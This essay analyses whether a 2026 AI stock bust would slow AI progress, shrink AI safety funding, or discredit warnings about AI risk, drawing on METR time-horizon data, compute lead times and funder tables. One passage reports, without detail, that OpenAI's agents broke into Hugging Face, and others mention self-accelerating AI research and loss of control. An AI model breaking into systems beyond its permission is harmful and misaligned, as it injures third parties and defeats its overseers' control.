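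The time horizons are less certain than their doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that changing how the calculation treated human completion times moved the doubling time by less than 10%. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If Astra's true horizon were 2.3 times longer or shorter than a week, the 7.2-month delay could be from about three months to nearly a year.

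The recent pace is also a problem for the formula. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If the horizon had doubled every seven months, it would have reached a 40-hour week around the start of 2028. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, about 16 months ahead of that schedule. The comparison is rough because METR has since changed its test suite, but the acceleration is so large that this change is not the most likely explanation.

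If compute alone had caused the recent acceleration in AI progress, growth in research compute would have had to rise from fivefold a year to more than twentyfold. The spending figures show no such jump, since the four largest hyperscalers raised their capex by 84% in a year. Developers may have found better ways to use the compute they had. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, works especially well on coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. If these gains run out, progress would again depend more on the amount of compute, and a bust would slow it more than the recent trend suggests.

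### AI that speeds up its own research

Whitfill and colleagues deliberately excluded a software-only singularity from their formula. In that scenario, AI systems do so much of the work of improving AI that progress keeps accelerating even without more chips. They excluded it by assuming that compute, not the supply of researchers, limits how fast methods improve. They say their forecasts are accurate only until such a singularity begins.

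AI was already speeding up research considerably by autumn 2026. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying internal data and interviewing employees, and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement, based on Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, gave a speedup of 1.9 times, but including models from all developers lowered it to 1.4.

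METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. Most of the recent gain would then come from AI's help, which the slowdown formula leaves out.

An appendix adds human researchers to the formula as a second input. OpenAI's staff had been growing 1.6-fold a year, and Whitfill and colleagues calculate that if this continued, halving compute growth would cut the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because a human workforce grows slowly. In a hypothetical case, a bust cuts the growth of research compute from fourfold to twofold a year, but AI agents make the effective research workforce grow fourfold a year. By the same equation, the horizon would grow only about 15% more slowly than before.

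That case overestimates the agents, because they also run on chips. A developer that loses half its compute can run half as many agents and has less compute for the experiments they design. METR observed the doubling at a company whose compute was growing quickly, so nobody knows how much of the doubling would remain after a spending cut.

The best evidence on whether a bust would slow dangerous progress is secret. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The redactions included the analysis of possible bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Mowshowitz, a commentator who thinks AI will probably kill everyone if it begins improving itself this soon, infers from the report that METR saw no bottleneck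 that would prevent further acceleration. But even if there is no bottleneck while money is plentiful, one could appear when money runs short.

Some evidence also suggests that AI is far from replacing researchers. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training models to choose a research direction is hard because success is vaguely defined and takes a long time to confirm.

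*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with the length of tasks that models complete in real work at OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam is right that benchmark tasks are cleaner than real work, and METR has always warned about this. The gap weakens the case for an imminent software-only singularity, but it does not contradict METR's finding at Anthropic, because an AI that chooses experiments poorly can still save researchers a great deal of time by writing and running them.

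### How long a spending cut would take to matter

The delays in the table are based on the assumption that compute growth halves immediately, which is unrealistic. Todd thinks past investment has already "baked in" a lot of future compute, so a cut might take a couple of years to have any effect. By then, further advances might have brought investors back. The reader who had started the discussion found this persuasive and became less worried that falling investment and slower progress would reinforce each other.

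GPT-6 Astra illustrates the lag. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) calls it OpenAI's first Stargate model, and OpenAI released it twenty months after announcing the Stargate data-center program in January 2025.

In 2025 Epoch AI estimated how these lead times grow with the size of the investment. A developer can rent a few hundred chips almost immediately, but one that needs far more has to wait for new data centers, power plants and eventually chip factories.

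| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| A new data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

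Epoch AI's best guess was that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. Investors want to see how much one generation of models earns before paying for the next, so longer lead times slow growth. OpenAI's stock of compute was worth over $15 billion in 2025 and growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but lengthening lead times would delay this to about 2035.

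By this argument, compute growth would slow even if the boom continued, so some of the delay that people hope a bust would bring may happen anyway. Epoch AI acknowledges that a determined builder can go much faster. Elon Musk's company xAI built its Colossus data center in 122 days, while a project of that size usually takes one or two years. Investors also might not wait for each generation's earnings if they could predict them better.

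If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow a hundredfold during the two-year lag, from one working week to about two working years. Even if it doubled every seven months, it would reach about eleven weeks. A cut that companies announced in early 2027 might therefore begin to slow progress only after AI had reached the capabilities that worried people most.

Lead times would also prolong a slowdown. If chipmakers canceled new factories during a bust, AI companies could not make up the lost capacity quickly when investors returned. The canceled factories would limit chip supply a few years later, possibly in the middle of the next boom.

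### What developers would do with less money

Revenue now covers part of AI developers' spending. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic was spending about $39 billion of revenue a year on computing and infrastructure, enough to rent more than three one-gigawatt sites at the earlier figure of $12 billion a year each. If outside funding stopped completely, Anthropic could not expand as planned, but it would still have a very large amount of compute.

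Compute would also get cheaper if other customers disappeared. Transformer pointed out in 2025 that companies with enough money and conviction to outlast a crash could buy compute for cents on the dollar and might even speed up their research. The owner of one of those $12 billion sites might accept $3 billion a year if the alternative was an empty building. At that price, a developer that had lost three-quarters of its budget could still rent as much as before.

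But the discount would help only once. If research compute had been growing fivefold a year, halving the price would provide about five months' worth of growth. After that, the survivors would again have to pay for new chips as the old ones wore out or became outdated. Transformer concluded that a crash would probably delay artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) despite the bargains, because almost none of the published forecasts allowed for a fall in investment.

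Research compute could fall by a much larger share than total compute. A developer can't easily cancel a half-built data center or a long lease, but it can move chips from research to paying customers in a day. The hypothetical developer described earlier would lose $20 billion of its $50 billion computing budget, or 40%, if outside funding stopped. If it had been spending $30 billion on research and made all the cuts there, its research compute would fall by two-thirds.

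Few developers would go that far, because customers leave when a rival has a better model. A developer could instead protect its next large training run and cut experiments. Whitfill and colleagues, following an Epoch AI analysis of OpenAI, assume that training takes only about a tenth of research compute, so a developer would have many experiments to cut. The next model would then arrive on schedule, but the one after it would suffer because researchers would have fewer new methods to use. Epoch AI similarly expected that developers could keep expanding their training runs fivefold a year for another year or two after growth in their total compute slowed, by giving training a larger share.

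More efficient methods are another reason to expect progress during a bust. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% range from roughly twofold to 37-fold. If that rate continued while training compute stopped growing, the horizon would still double about every 14 or 15 months, almost exactly the pace in the first row of the earlier table, where compute growth only halves.

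Whether the 3.5-fold rate could continue depends on where new methods come from. If they come mainly from large experiments, their development would slow along with compute, as assumed in the formula. If a shortage of compute makes researchers more inventive, it might not slow. DeepSeek's 2025 reasoning model gives some support to the second possibility, because the company developed it with far less computing power than its American rivals had. But DeepSeek could also learn from what those better-funded rivals had already shown to be possible.

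### Compute and capabilities at the end of 2026

AI shares had been falling for two months by early December 2026, but AI was still improving quickly. The companies' latest spending plans, from October, also pointed to more compute in 2027.

GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Progress was also faster than some well-informed people had expected. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of around 40. Within weeks Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) she wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative. The 12-hour estimate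 was very uncertain, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. By November METR had added longer tasks, and its estimate was about a working week, close to the top of Cotra's range.

AI models were less impressive at ordinary jobs. Epoch AI gave six models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. This is a limit on what AI can do, but it gives no reason to think progress has slowed.

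None of these results can confirm or refute the claim that a bust slows progress. Developers trained the models of autumn 2026 on chips ordered well before the sell-off, which had not yet led to a general spending cut. The first useful evidence would be canceled orders or a fall in the compute developers allocate to research. Benchmark scores might not show any effect until 2028.

### Delay and catch-up

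A delay lowers risk only if people use the time to prepare. Safety researchers could find better ways to detect when a model is deceiving them, software companies could repair flaws before AI finds them, and governments could hire people who understand the technology. All of this also takes money, which might be scarce in a bust. A planned slowdown could reduce work on capabilities while protecting work on safety, but in a bust organizations would cut whatever they could no longer afford, which could include safety work.

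Progress could also rebound suddenly after a bust. People who oppose pausing AI often warn of a hardware overhang, in which chips accumulate during the pause and developers then use them all at once for larger training runs. Capabilities would jump before anyone had adapted. For example, if training compute normally grew fivefold a year but stayed flat for two years, developers would have to increase it 125-fold in the third year to catch up. With k at 0.454 and no change in methods, the horizon would lengthen ninefold that year, compared with twofold in a normal year. The first two years would be safer than on the original path, but the third would be far more dangerous than any year on that path.

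A bust is less likely than a legal pause to produce such a jump. If a law limited training while customers kept buying AI services, factories would go on making chips that developers could later use for training. In a bust, customers and investors would stop paying for chips, so factories would make fewer. Existing chips would lose much of their value within a few years, and the long lead times for factories would make a 125-fold increase in one year almost impossible. Empty buildings with working power connections would last longer than the chips and shorten the recovery somewhat. New ideas could also build up if researchers kept finding methods they could not afford to try at full scale.

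The time gained might also be less useful if the slowdown hit American developers harder than Chinese ones, since the Americans could lose part of their lead.

After a bust, people could still use existing models for cyberattacks or to design weapons, and cheap leftover compute would let them run more copies for the same money. Slower progress would help most against dangers that would come from systems more capable than those of 2026, especially loss of control. Even then, spending would have to fall early enough to affect the training of those systems and stay low long enough for people to use the delay.

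## The claim that a bust would starve safety work

A slowdown helps only if somebody pays people to use the extra time, and much of the money for safety work comes from people whom AI has made rich. In *AI stocks could crash. And that could have implications for AI safety*, Todd (2024) warned that a crash would therefore lead to fewer grants. Nvidia's shares had fallen 60% in 2022, and option prices implied about a 15% chance that they would halve within a year. Todd expected donors' other investments to fall at the same time, so their capital might halve too.

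He also worried that canceled projects would hurt morale and set off quarrels, and that hostile press coverage of the quarrels would hurt morale further. Still, he expected a milder shortage than the one in 2023, after the crypto crash. Both the field and the AI wealth that funds it have grown a great deal since he wrote.

### Who pays for safety work

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists it and twelve others, with best guesses of what each gives. The guesses add up to about $570 million in 2025 and $1.85 billion in 2026, though some money appears twice because funders also give through one another.

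| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Where the money comes from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Mainly Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | Its stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Wealthy donors whom it advises |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million | More than a dozen donors |
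| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Jaan Tallinn, joined in 2026 by Moskovitz |
| Eight others | About $62 million | About $238 million | Various |

Coefficient's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general, so not all of it will go to AI safety. Its public database showed $287 million of such grants for 2026 by the autumn. Manifund found three large grants missing from the database, which bring the total to about $527 million.

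Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Tuna, invested early in Anthropic. In 2025 they moved their stake into a nonprofit so that they would not profit from it personally, according to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The shares will lose just as much value in a bust as if the couple had kept them. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz's and Tallinn's wealth depends heavily on AI, but gives no figures. The suspicion deserves some weight because Chen founded Manifund and knows the funders well.

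The OpenAI Foundation's exposure is much easier to work out, because nearly everything it owns is a claim on OpenAI. It began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended the year with $140.2 billion of OpenAI equity and rights to another $26.8 billion of shares, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

This is less alarming for the foundation's grantees than it sounds, because the foundation gives away very little of what it has. The $250 million expected for AI safety in 2026 is 0.15% of its $167 billion. If OpenAI lost 80% of its value, the foundation would still have $33 billion, and the same grants would be 0.75% of that. Its difficulty in a bust would be finding buyers for its OpenAI shares, which do not yet trade on a stock exchange.

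Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at the price of the November share sale. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, or $75 billion at its $1.5 trillion valuation. Many of its 5,300 employees want to give too, but most cannot sell or donate the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. Anthropic matches employees' gifts of shares with more shares, so a fall in the share price would reduce the value of both the gift and the match.

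*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety, since the donors also care about global health, animal welfare and other causes. If a twentieth did, it would be $2 billion a year, more than all thirteen funders expected to give in 2026. The largest loss from a bust would probably be this future money, not the grants organizations already depend on.

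### What a fall in AI shares does to a grant budget

Suppose a foundation has $1 billion, holds 60% of it in AI shares and gives away 5% of its assets each year. The last column uses an 80% fall, the size Chen asked colleagues about. One colleague passed on an estimate from Anthropic's Claude that the leading developers had a 10% chance of losing that much value or revenue within two years. The colleague's own guess would have been higher.

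| | Before | AI shares fall 50% | AI shares fall 50%, the rest 20% | AI shares fall 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI shares | $600 million | $300 million | $300 million | $120 million |
| Other assets | $400 million | $400 million | $320 million | $400 million |
| Total | $1 billion | $700 million | $620 million | $520 million |
| Grants at 5% | $50 million | $35 million | $31 million | $26 million |

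New applicants would suffer more than the bottom row shows. If the foundation had already promised $30 million of next year's grants, a 50% fall in AI shares would cut the money for new grants from $20 million to $5 million. If its other assets fell as well, only $1 million would be left.

The foundation could also spend a larger share of its assets. Giving $50 million a year out of $700 million would take about 7%, which it could keep up for many years. Donors who think dangerous AI may arrive within a decade have little reason to preserve their capital forever. A donor who had planned to spend $1 billion at $100 million a year could keep giving the same amount after a fall to $700 million and run out after seven years instead of ten, ignoring investment returns. If AI progress has slowed, spreading the money over more years makes sense, but if only share prices have changed, cutting grants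 would be a mistake.

How much the shares had risen beforehand also matters. If the foundation's AI shares had tripled from $200 million during the boom, it would still be richer after the 50% fall than before the boom. The organizations in trouble would be those that had hired expecting the peak to last. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety work and also makes grants, grew from 6 to 20 staff in six months of 2026 and plans to reach about 50 within a year. An organization growing that fast can get into difficulty even if its funders only stop increasing their grants.

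### What happened after FTX

The crypto exchange FTX, run by Sam Bankman-Fried, went bankrupt in November 2022. Its charitable arm, the Future Fund, had opened only that February and had committed about $160 million by September for work on AI, pandemics and other long-term risks. The fund's staff resigned as FTX collapsed and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honor many of its promises. The bankrupt company's lawyers also asked charities to return money they had already received. Effective Ventures, a group of charities, agreed to return about $27 million.

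Grantees who had lost their funding could not easily turn to Open Philanthropy, because Meta's shares lost nearly two-thirds of their value in the same year. Todd believed that Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, still held Meta shares in 2024.

Funding recovered within about three years. In 2025 Coefficient alone gave two and a half times as much to AI safety as the Future Fund had committed to all its causes. Effective altruism, the movement behind much of this giving, tries to work out how donations can do the most good. Its reputation took longer to recover. A federal court sentenced Bankman-Fried, one of its best-known supporters, to 25 years in prison for fraud. *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* (Dina, August 2026) still described the movement as recovering.

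FTX's promised grants depended on money that turned out not to exist, whereas donors whose AI shares halved in value would still have the other half, and no bankruptcy lawyer could demand old grants back. An AI bust should be gentler in that respect, but FTX was one donor, and a bust would hit most of the large ones at once. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder, but having several funders offers much less protection if they all own AI shares.

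### Safety teams inside companies

AI companies also employ safety researchers and pay for the compute they use. Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* argues that companies have comparatively weak commercial incentives to invest in this work. A company bears the whole cost of its safety research, while much of the benefit goes to people who are not its customers. If cash runs short, managers have a reason to protect whatever brings in revenue.

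Safety researchers also compete with everyone else in the company for chips. The hypothetical developer in the previous section had to cut its research compute from $30 billion a year to $10 billion after losing all its outside funding. If it protected a $3 billion training run, all other research, including safety experiments, would have to share $7 billion instead of $27 billion. The compute budget for safety would fall by 74% even if managers cut it no more deeply than other research.

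The evidence that companies cut safety teams first is thin. During the technology downturn of 2022 and 2023, Microsoft eliminated an ethics and society team while laying off 10,000 people, and Twitter cut its machine-learning ethics team after Elon Musk bought the company. Those teams worked on issues such as fairness and responsible product design, not on catastrophic risk. Both companies also cut many other jobs, so the cuts show that such teams are not protected from layoffs, but don't show that companies cut them before others.

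OpenAI's record suggests that a lack of money may not be the main problem for safety work. In 2023 it promised a fifth of the compute it had then secured to a new team working on how to control superhuman AI. It disbanded the team in May 2024, and Jan Leike, who had helped lead it, complained that it had struggled to get compute. Investors were eager to fund OpenAI at the time, and a team that struggled to get compute then would have little reason to expect more in a bust.

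Coefficient also points out that some safety work helps sell products. Businesses will not give an AI agent access to their computers if they expect it to leak data or break into someone else's network, so companies would probably keep testing for such failures even when money was short. Research on controlling systems more capable than any now on sale matters most for preventing loss of control, but it is much easier to postpone.

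### Mission hedging

Todd himself pointed out that if AI slows down, safety work becomes less urgent, so donors may not mind having less money for it. Some of them hold AI shares for this reason. This is called mission hedging: holding assets that gain value in the scenarios where a cause most needs money.

For example, a donor thinks that fast and slow AI progress are equally likely, and that a dollar of safety work does twice as much good if progress is fast. The donor can put $100 into AI shares, which will be worth $150 if progress is fast and $50 if it is slow, or into something safe that will be worth $100 either way. Counting a dollar spent in the slow world as one unit of good, the choices compare like this:

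| | Good done if progress is fast | Good done if progress is slow | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI shares | 300 | 50 | 175 |
| Safe asset | 200 | 100 | 150 |

Both investments are worth $100 on average, but the AI shares do more good because they pay out when money is more useful. A reader of Chen's draft similarly suggested that a crash might be fine because funding would be much less useful in that world.

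The hedge works only if share prices and AI progress move together. If progress is fast regardless of share prices, and the shares are equally likely to end up at $150 or $50, both choices do 200 units of good on average, so the hedge adds risk without doing more good. It does less good on average if the first dollars do the most good, as they usually do when a charity has salaries to pay.

In autumn 2026, AI shares fell for two months while AI kept improving quickly, which is what a mission hedger should fear. Todd had warned that donors might lose money without any large change in when dangerous AI would arrive. Two months prove little about a ten-year hedge, but safety organizations pay their staff every month, so a hedge that works eventually may still fail them when they need the money.

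### Cheaper researchers, cheaper chips and public money

Each dollar of a smaller budget might also buy more work. Developers pay their staff partly in shares, so when share prices fall, nonprofit jobs become more attractive, and laid-off engineers may look for one. In the worked example, a foundation whose grants fell by 30% could support as much work as before if the cost of that work also fell by 30%. Costs are unlikely to fall that far, because charities have already agreed to pay their current staff's salaries.

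The price of computing could fall by much more than that if data-center owners were desperate for tenants. This would help academics and small nonprofits, who often cannot afford large experiments, but it would also help everyone else. A reader commenting on *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* worried that researchers freed from the pressure to release products would use cheap chips to invent new, more efficient kinds of AI.

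Government institutes are better protected, because taxpayers fund them regardless of Nvidia's share price. The UK AI Security Institute tests advanced models and pays for outside research. In the United States, the defense research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation offer universities awards of about $1.5 million for a year's work on understanding and controlling AI. A bust confined to the AI sector should have little effect on these budgets, although a recession would put pressure on them.

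But even some of the public work depends on AI companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business are among the backers of the UK institute's Alignment Project, a research fund of over £27 million. In October 2026 Nvidia promised British researchers computing worth $250 million over five years to study the safety and security of AI agents. Nvidia could easily afford this after a bust, but a poorer company might not renew such a gift.

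### The conflict of interest

Some people think safety work should never have depended on AI wealth. One reader of Todd's post compared safety donors who own AI shares to climate donors who invest in oil. Such donors may hesitate to support a pause in AI development or to fund research that could hurt the companies they invest in. They may also persuade themselves that dangerous AI is still far off, because waiting lets their shares grow. On this view, independence would be worth losing some of the money.

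Donors can put their shares into a foundation, as Tuna and Moskovitz did with their Anthropic stake, so that they cannot profit personally. But a subtler conflict of interest remains, because a donor who hopes to give away $10 billion instead of $1 billion still wants the shares to rise.

Coefficient went further in October 2026, announcing that by default it and Good Ventures would keep no stake in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in, and would donate the equity to the Against Malaria Foundation. It wants to fund AI policy without having a financial interest in the companies that the policy would affect. A fall in the value of those companies would therefore reduce funding for mosquito nets rather than for AI safety. The rule covers only companies that Coefficient backs as part of its charitable work, so the fortune behind its grants remains as dependent on AI as before. The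 Astralis Foundation has a simpler policy and takes no money from major AI companies or their employees.

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, OpenAI asked the nonprofit Redwood Research to help investigate. Coefficient has granted Redwood more than $70 million over two years. Stan concludes that independent scrutiny of AI companies now depends on what those companies are worth. It also depends on donors who invested early in Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. A critic of Redwood's findings could reasonably raise both facts, though neither shows that its work was biased.

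A bust would not remove the conflict of interest. Donors whose shares have halved may want a recovery even more than they wanted further gains. Selling some of the shares and buying other assets would reduce both the conflict and the risk of sudden funding cuts.

The usual defense of holding AI shares is that selling them gives up too much potential gain. In 2024 its supporters imagined AI companies growing from 5% of the stock market to 50%. If all other companies kept their value, AI shares would rise 19-fold and the whole market would not quite double, so a donor who owned the whole market would end up with a tenth as much as one who held only AI shares. By 2026, seven technology companies already made up about 35% of the American market. If that group stood for AI and grew to 70%, its shares would rise a little over fourfold and the market a little over twofold, leaving the donor who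 owned the whole market with about half as much. That is still a large loss, but the case for diversifying is much stronger than when Todd wrote.

### Grants and jobs since October 2026

No funder or company is publicly known to have cut safety grants or jobs because of the autumn sell-off. Some programs closed or paused during 2026, but for other stated reasons. The Long-Term Future Fund, which had given $5–6 million a year until 2024, closed in August, and its managers partly blamed institutional friction over the kinds of grants they wanted to make. The Future of Life Institute paused its PhD fellowships to reassess the program. The Survival and Flourishing Fund cut about $1.4 million from the grants it had announced in September, but the remaining $63 million was more than twice the top of its original estimate.

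Other funders were expanding. Lightcone Commons, a new platform through which several donors give together, had expected a first round of $15–25 million but by November expected about $45 million. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, reported in mid-October that money was also going into politics. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, found that campaign groups favoring AI safety had become a major source of election funding. Leading the Future, their best-known opponent, reported no new donations for the quarter to September.

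All this is weak evidence that safety funding can withstand a bust. Manifund last updated its figures on November 1, before Nvidia's worst weeks, and donors had chosen many of the grants before prices began to fall. Foundations usually set annual budgets, so cuts might not appear until 2027. Most of Anthropic's employees won't know until spring how much they can sell their shares for. If the price were then half what it was in the November sale, the founders' pledge would be worth $56 billion instead of $112 billion, still about thirty times what all the listed funders expected to spend on AI safety in 2026.

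## The claim that a bust would discredit warnings about AI risk

Grants can pay for safety research, but turning that research into rules takes officials who believe that AI could soon be dangerous. Leicht argued in August 2025 that a fall in AI share prices could destroy that belief even if AI kept improving. People who work on the risks of advanced AI had earned officials' trust by correctly predicting fast progress. To someone who follows AI through the headlines, a collapse in AI shares would look like proof that they were wrong.

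Leicht expected AI itself to survive a bust, because investors had already committed most of the money for the next few years of data centers and many researchers at the leading developers cared about more than pay. But AI companies rely on governments, which buy their products, ease the rules on permits and energy for data centers, and have mostly spared them strict regulation. If officials decided AI was a fad, they might withdraw some of this help, which would make investors more nervous and push prices down further. Policymakers were already asking whether GPT-5 was a flop after its muted reception.

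### Leicht's four consequences

Leicht thought that a bust would discredit the most effective advocates of taking AI seriously. They had played up the most impressive test results and investment figures and avoided mentioning signs of slower progress. Officials keep memos and meeting notes, so they could compare what an advocate told them before and after the bust.

Policies that promote AI would also lose support. Governments had justified subsidies and faster permits by promising that AI would bring economic and military advantages. Environmentalists, trade unions and others who had lost the arguments over these policies would cite the market losses as proof that officials had fallen for a sales pitch.

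Policies against catastrophic risk would be more vulnerable, because they had fewer supporters to begin with. A law meant to prevent loss of control appeals only to people who think AI may become powerful enough to escape control. Leicht thought the American right tended to reject such regulation, while the left tended to reject the premise that AI could become that powerful. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *The left is missing out on AI*, similarly argued that the left had persuaded itself that AI was something to hate, mock and ignore all at once.

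The fourth consequence was that populist campaigns against AI would become more attractive. Leicht believed experts had held these campaigns back by being mostly right about what AI would do. Once people could say the bubble had burst, a politician could dismiss the experts and campaign on anger at technology companies.

### Keeping quiet, and the flip to impossibility

Leicht advised advocates to "do nothing" when the fall came. Those who had built their reputations on aggressive forecasts should disappear for a while and return when interest in AI picked up. He thought it was too late for them to sound cautious, because sceptics would quote every new qualification as a confession. It might be accurate for them to say that they had predicted a certain technical trend, not that share prices would hold up, but repeating this in public would remind everyone of the contrast.

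This advice makes sense for protecting a reputation but is harder to defend as a way of reducing risk. Leicht himself thought that AI would keep advancing through a bust and that good policy would still be necessary. If the most knowledgeable people go quiet for a year while models learn to break into well-defended networks, officials will hear mainly from people who think the danger has passed. Advocates who openly say which forecasts failed and which held up may lose some trust at first, but they will deserve more of it later.

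He did think a small bust could help by separating the debate about advanced AI from the success of particular products. Some of the most serious risks come from models that developers use internally before releasing them, and sales figures and product launches reveal little about those.

In 2025, AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that if there was a bubble and it popped, people would go from seeing artificial general intelligence (AGI) as inevitable to seeing it as impossible. Gao expected that most people would find it hard not to conform, and would judge someone who had predicted AGI soon even more harshly than if the forecast had failed without a crash. Gao advised people to remember during the boom that this shift was coming, to avoid both too much excitement and too little.

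Another researcher replied that the question hardly mattered, because they were already working as fast as they could to understand AI systems and a bust would not change that. This is a fair answer from someone doing technical research, but an advocate who has to persuade legislators needs to care more about what legislators believe.

### The case that the warnings deserve to lose credibility

Leicht and Gao assume that the warnings are broadly right and that a bust would discredit them unfairly. In *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, Scherer treats the warnings as part of the problem. Scherer is a fellow at the Open Markets Institute, an American think tank that opposes monopolies. He argues that even politicians who distrust technology companies have accepted those companies' central claim, that AI is about to transform everything. His main example is Senator Bernie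 Sanders, who warned that AI could replace up to 97 million American jobs within ten years. Sanders's staff got the number by asking ChatGPT which occupations were vulnerable.

According to Scherer, language models produce plausible text regardless of whether it is true, so their errors cannot be fixed and they will not replace workers on a mass scale. He sees a crash as the real threat to jobs, since the eight most valuable American companies make up nearly 40% of the S&P 500 and are all heavily exposed to AI. He argues that politicians who talk about mass unemployment or extinction help keep the boom going and let the industry set the terms of the debate.

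His best argument holds even if AI is useful. Many of the loans that fund the data centers fall due within a few years, so a crash is likely even if AI transforms the economy but takes longer than investors expect. On this view, anyone who gives officials an early date for the transformation is helping to justify loans that can be repaid only if it comes that early. If the loans went bad, the public would have good reason to trust that person less.

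Scherer's point about the loans still holds, but his evidence about what AI can do is out of date. He cites a 2025 experiment in which generative AI made programmers 19% slower, although they believed it had made them faster by about the same amount. METR found that by autumn 2026 AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research considerably. Thousands of businesses were also paying Anthropic large sums by then, which is hard to reconcile with the tools doing more harm than good.

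He does not show that talk of catastrophe attracts investors. It could, since a technology powerful enough to be dangerous might also be very profitable, but it could equally scare them by making strict regulation more likely. Other critics go further and attribute the warnings to the industry's own interests. Strom's *Just Because the AI Doomerism Is Overhyped* (2026), published on the conservative site HotAir, calls them a ploy to create a cartel that is too big to fail. Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* describes human extinction as a story that the AI industry has imposed on everyone else. These explanations fit some executives better than outside campaigners. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known of those who expect advanced AI to kill everyone, supports a moratorium on building data centers, which would hinder the companies that need them.

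Leicht's own account partly supports Scherer, though. If advocates did use investment totals to show how important AI was becoming, they chose to tie their credibility to those totals.

In late 2025, a critic within the effective altruism movement similarly argued to fellow members that the same optimism about AI was driving both investment and the belief that AGI was near, so a bust would be a strong sign that the optimism was mistaken. The critic hoped that members would then question their beliefs as seriously as they had after FTX collapsed, and warned them not to reinterpret a failed forecast as "essentially correct" or keep postponing the predicted date by a year or two.

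The critic also cited a survey in which 76% of AI experts thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Someone replied that "unlikely" could still mean a chance of more than 10%, which would be enough to justify the movement's work on AI. That is true but incomplete, because the money has other good uses and people mean very different things by "unlikely".

One defender of the critic's inference compared AI with chess. A computer that could not play chess would clearly not be close to general intelligence, though one that plays well may still be decades away from it. Similarly, if AI cannot earn a profit helping office workers, AGI is probably not near. But the defender also said that investors were not betting on AGI, only on useful office software and better customer service. If so, a price fall would be evidence about the market for those products,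 and it would count against AGI only if they had disappointed because the models were not good enough.

### What a price fall reveals about AI progress

A small calculation shows how much a fall in AI share prices should change someone's mind about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Suppose a person thinks there is a 30% chance that it will arrive within ten years. They think AI shares have a 40% chance of halving in the next two years if it will arrive within that decade, and a 60% chance if it won't.

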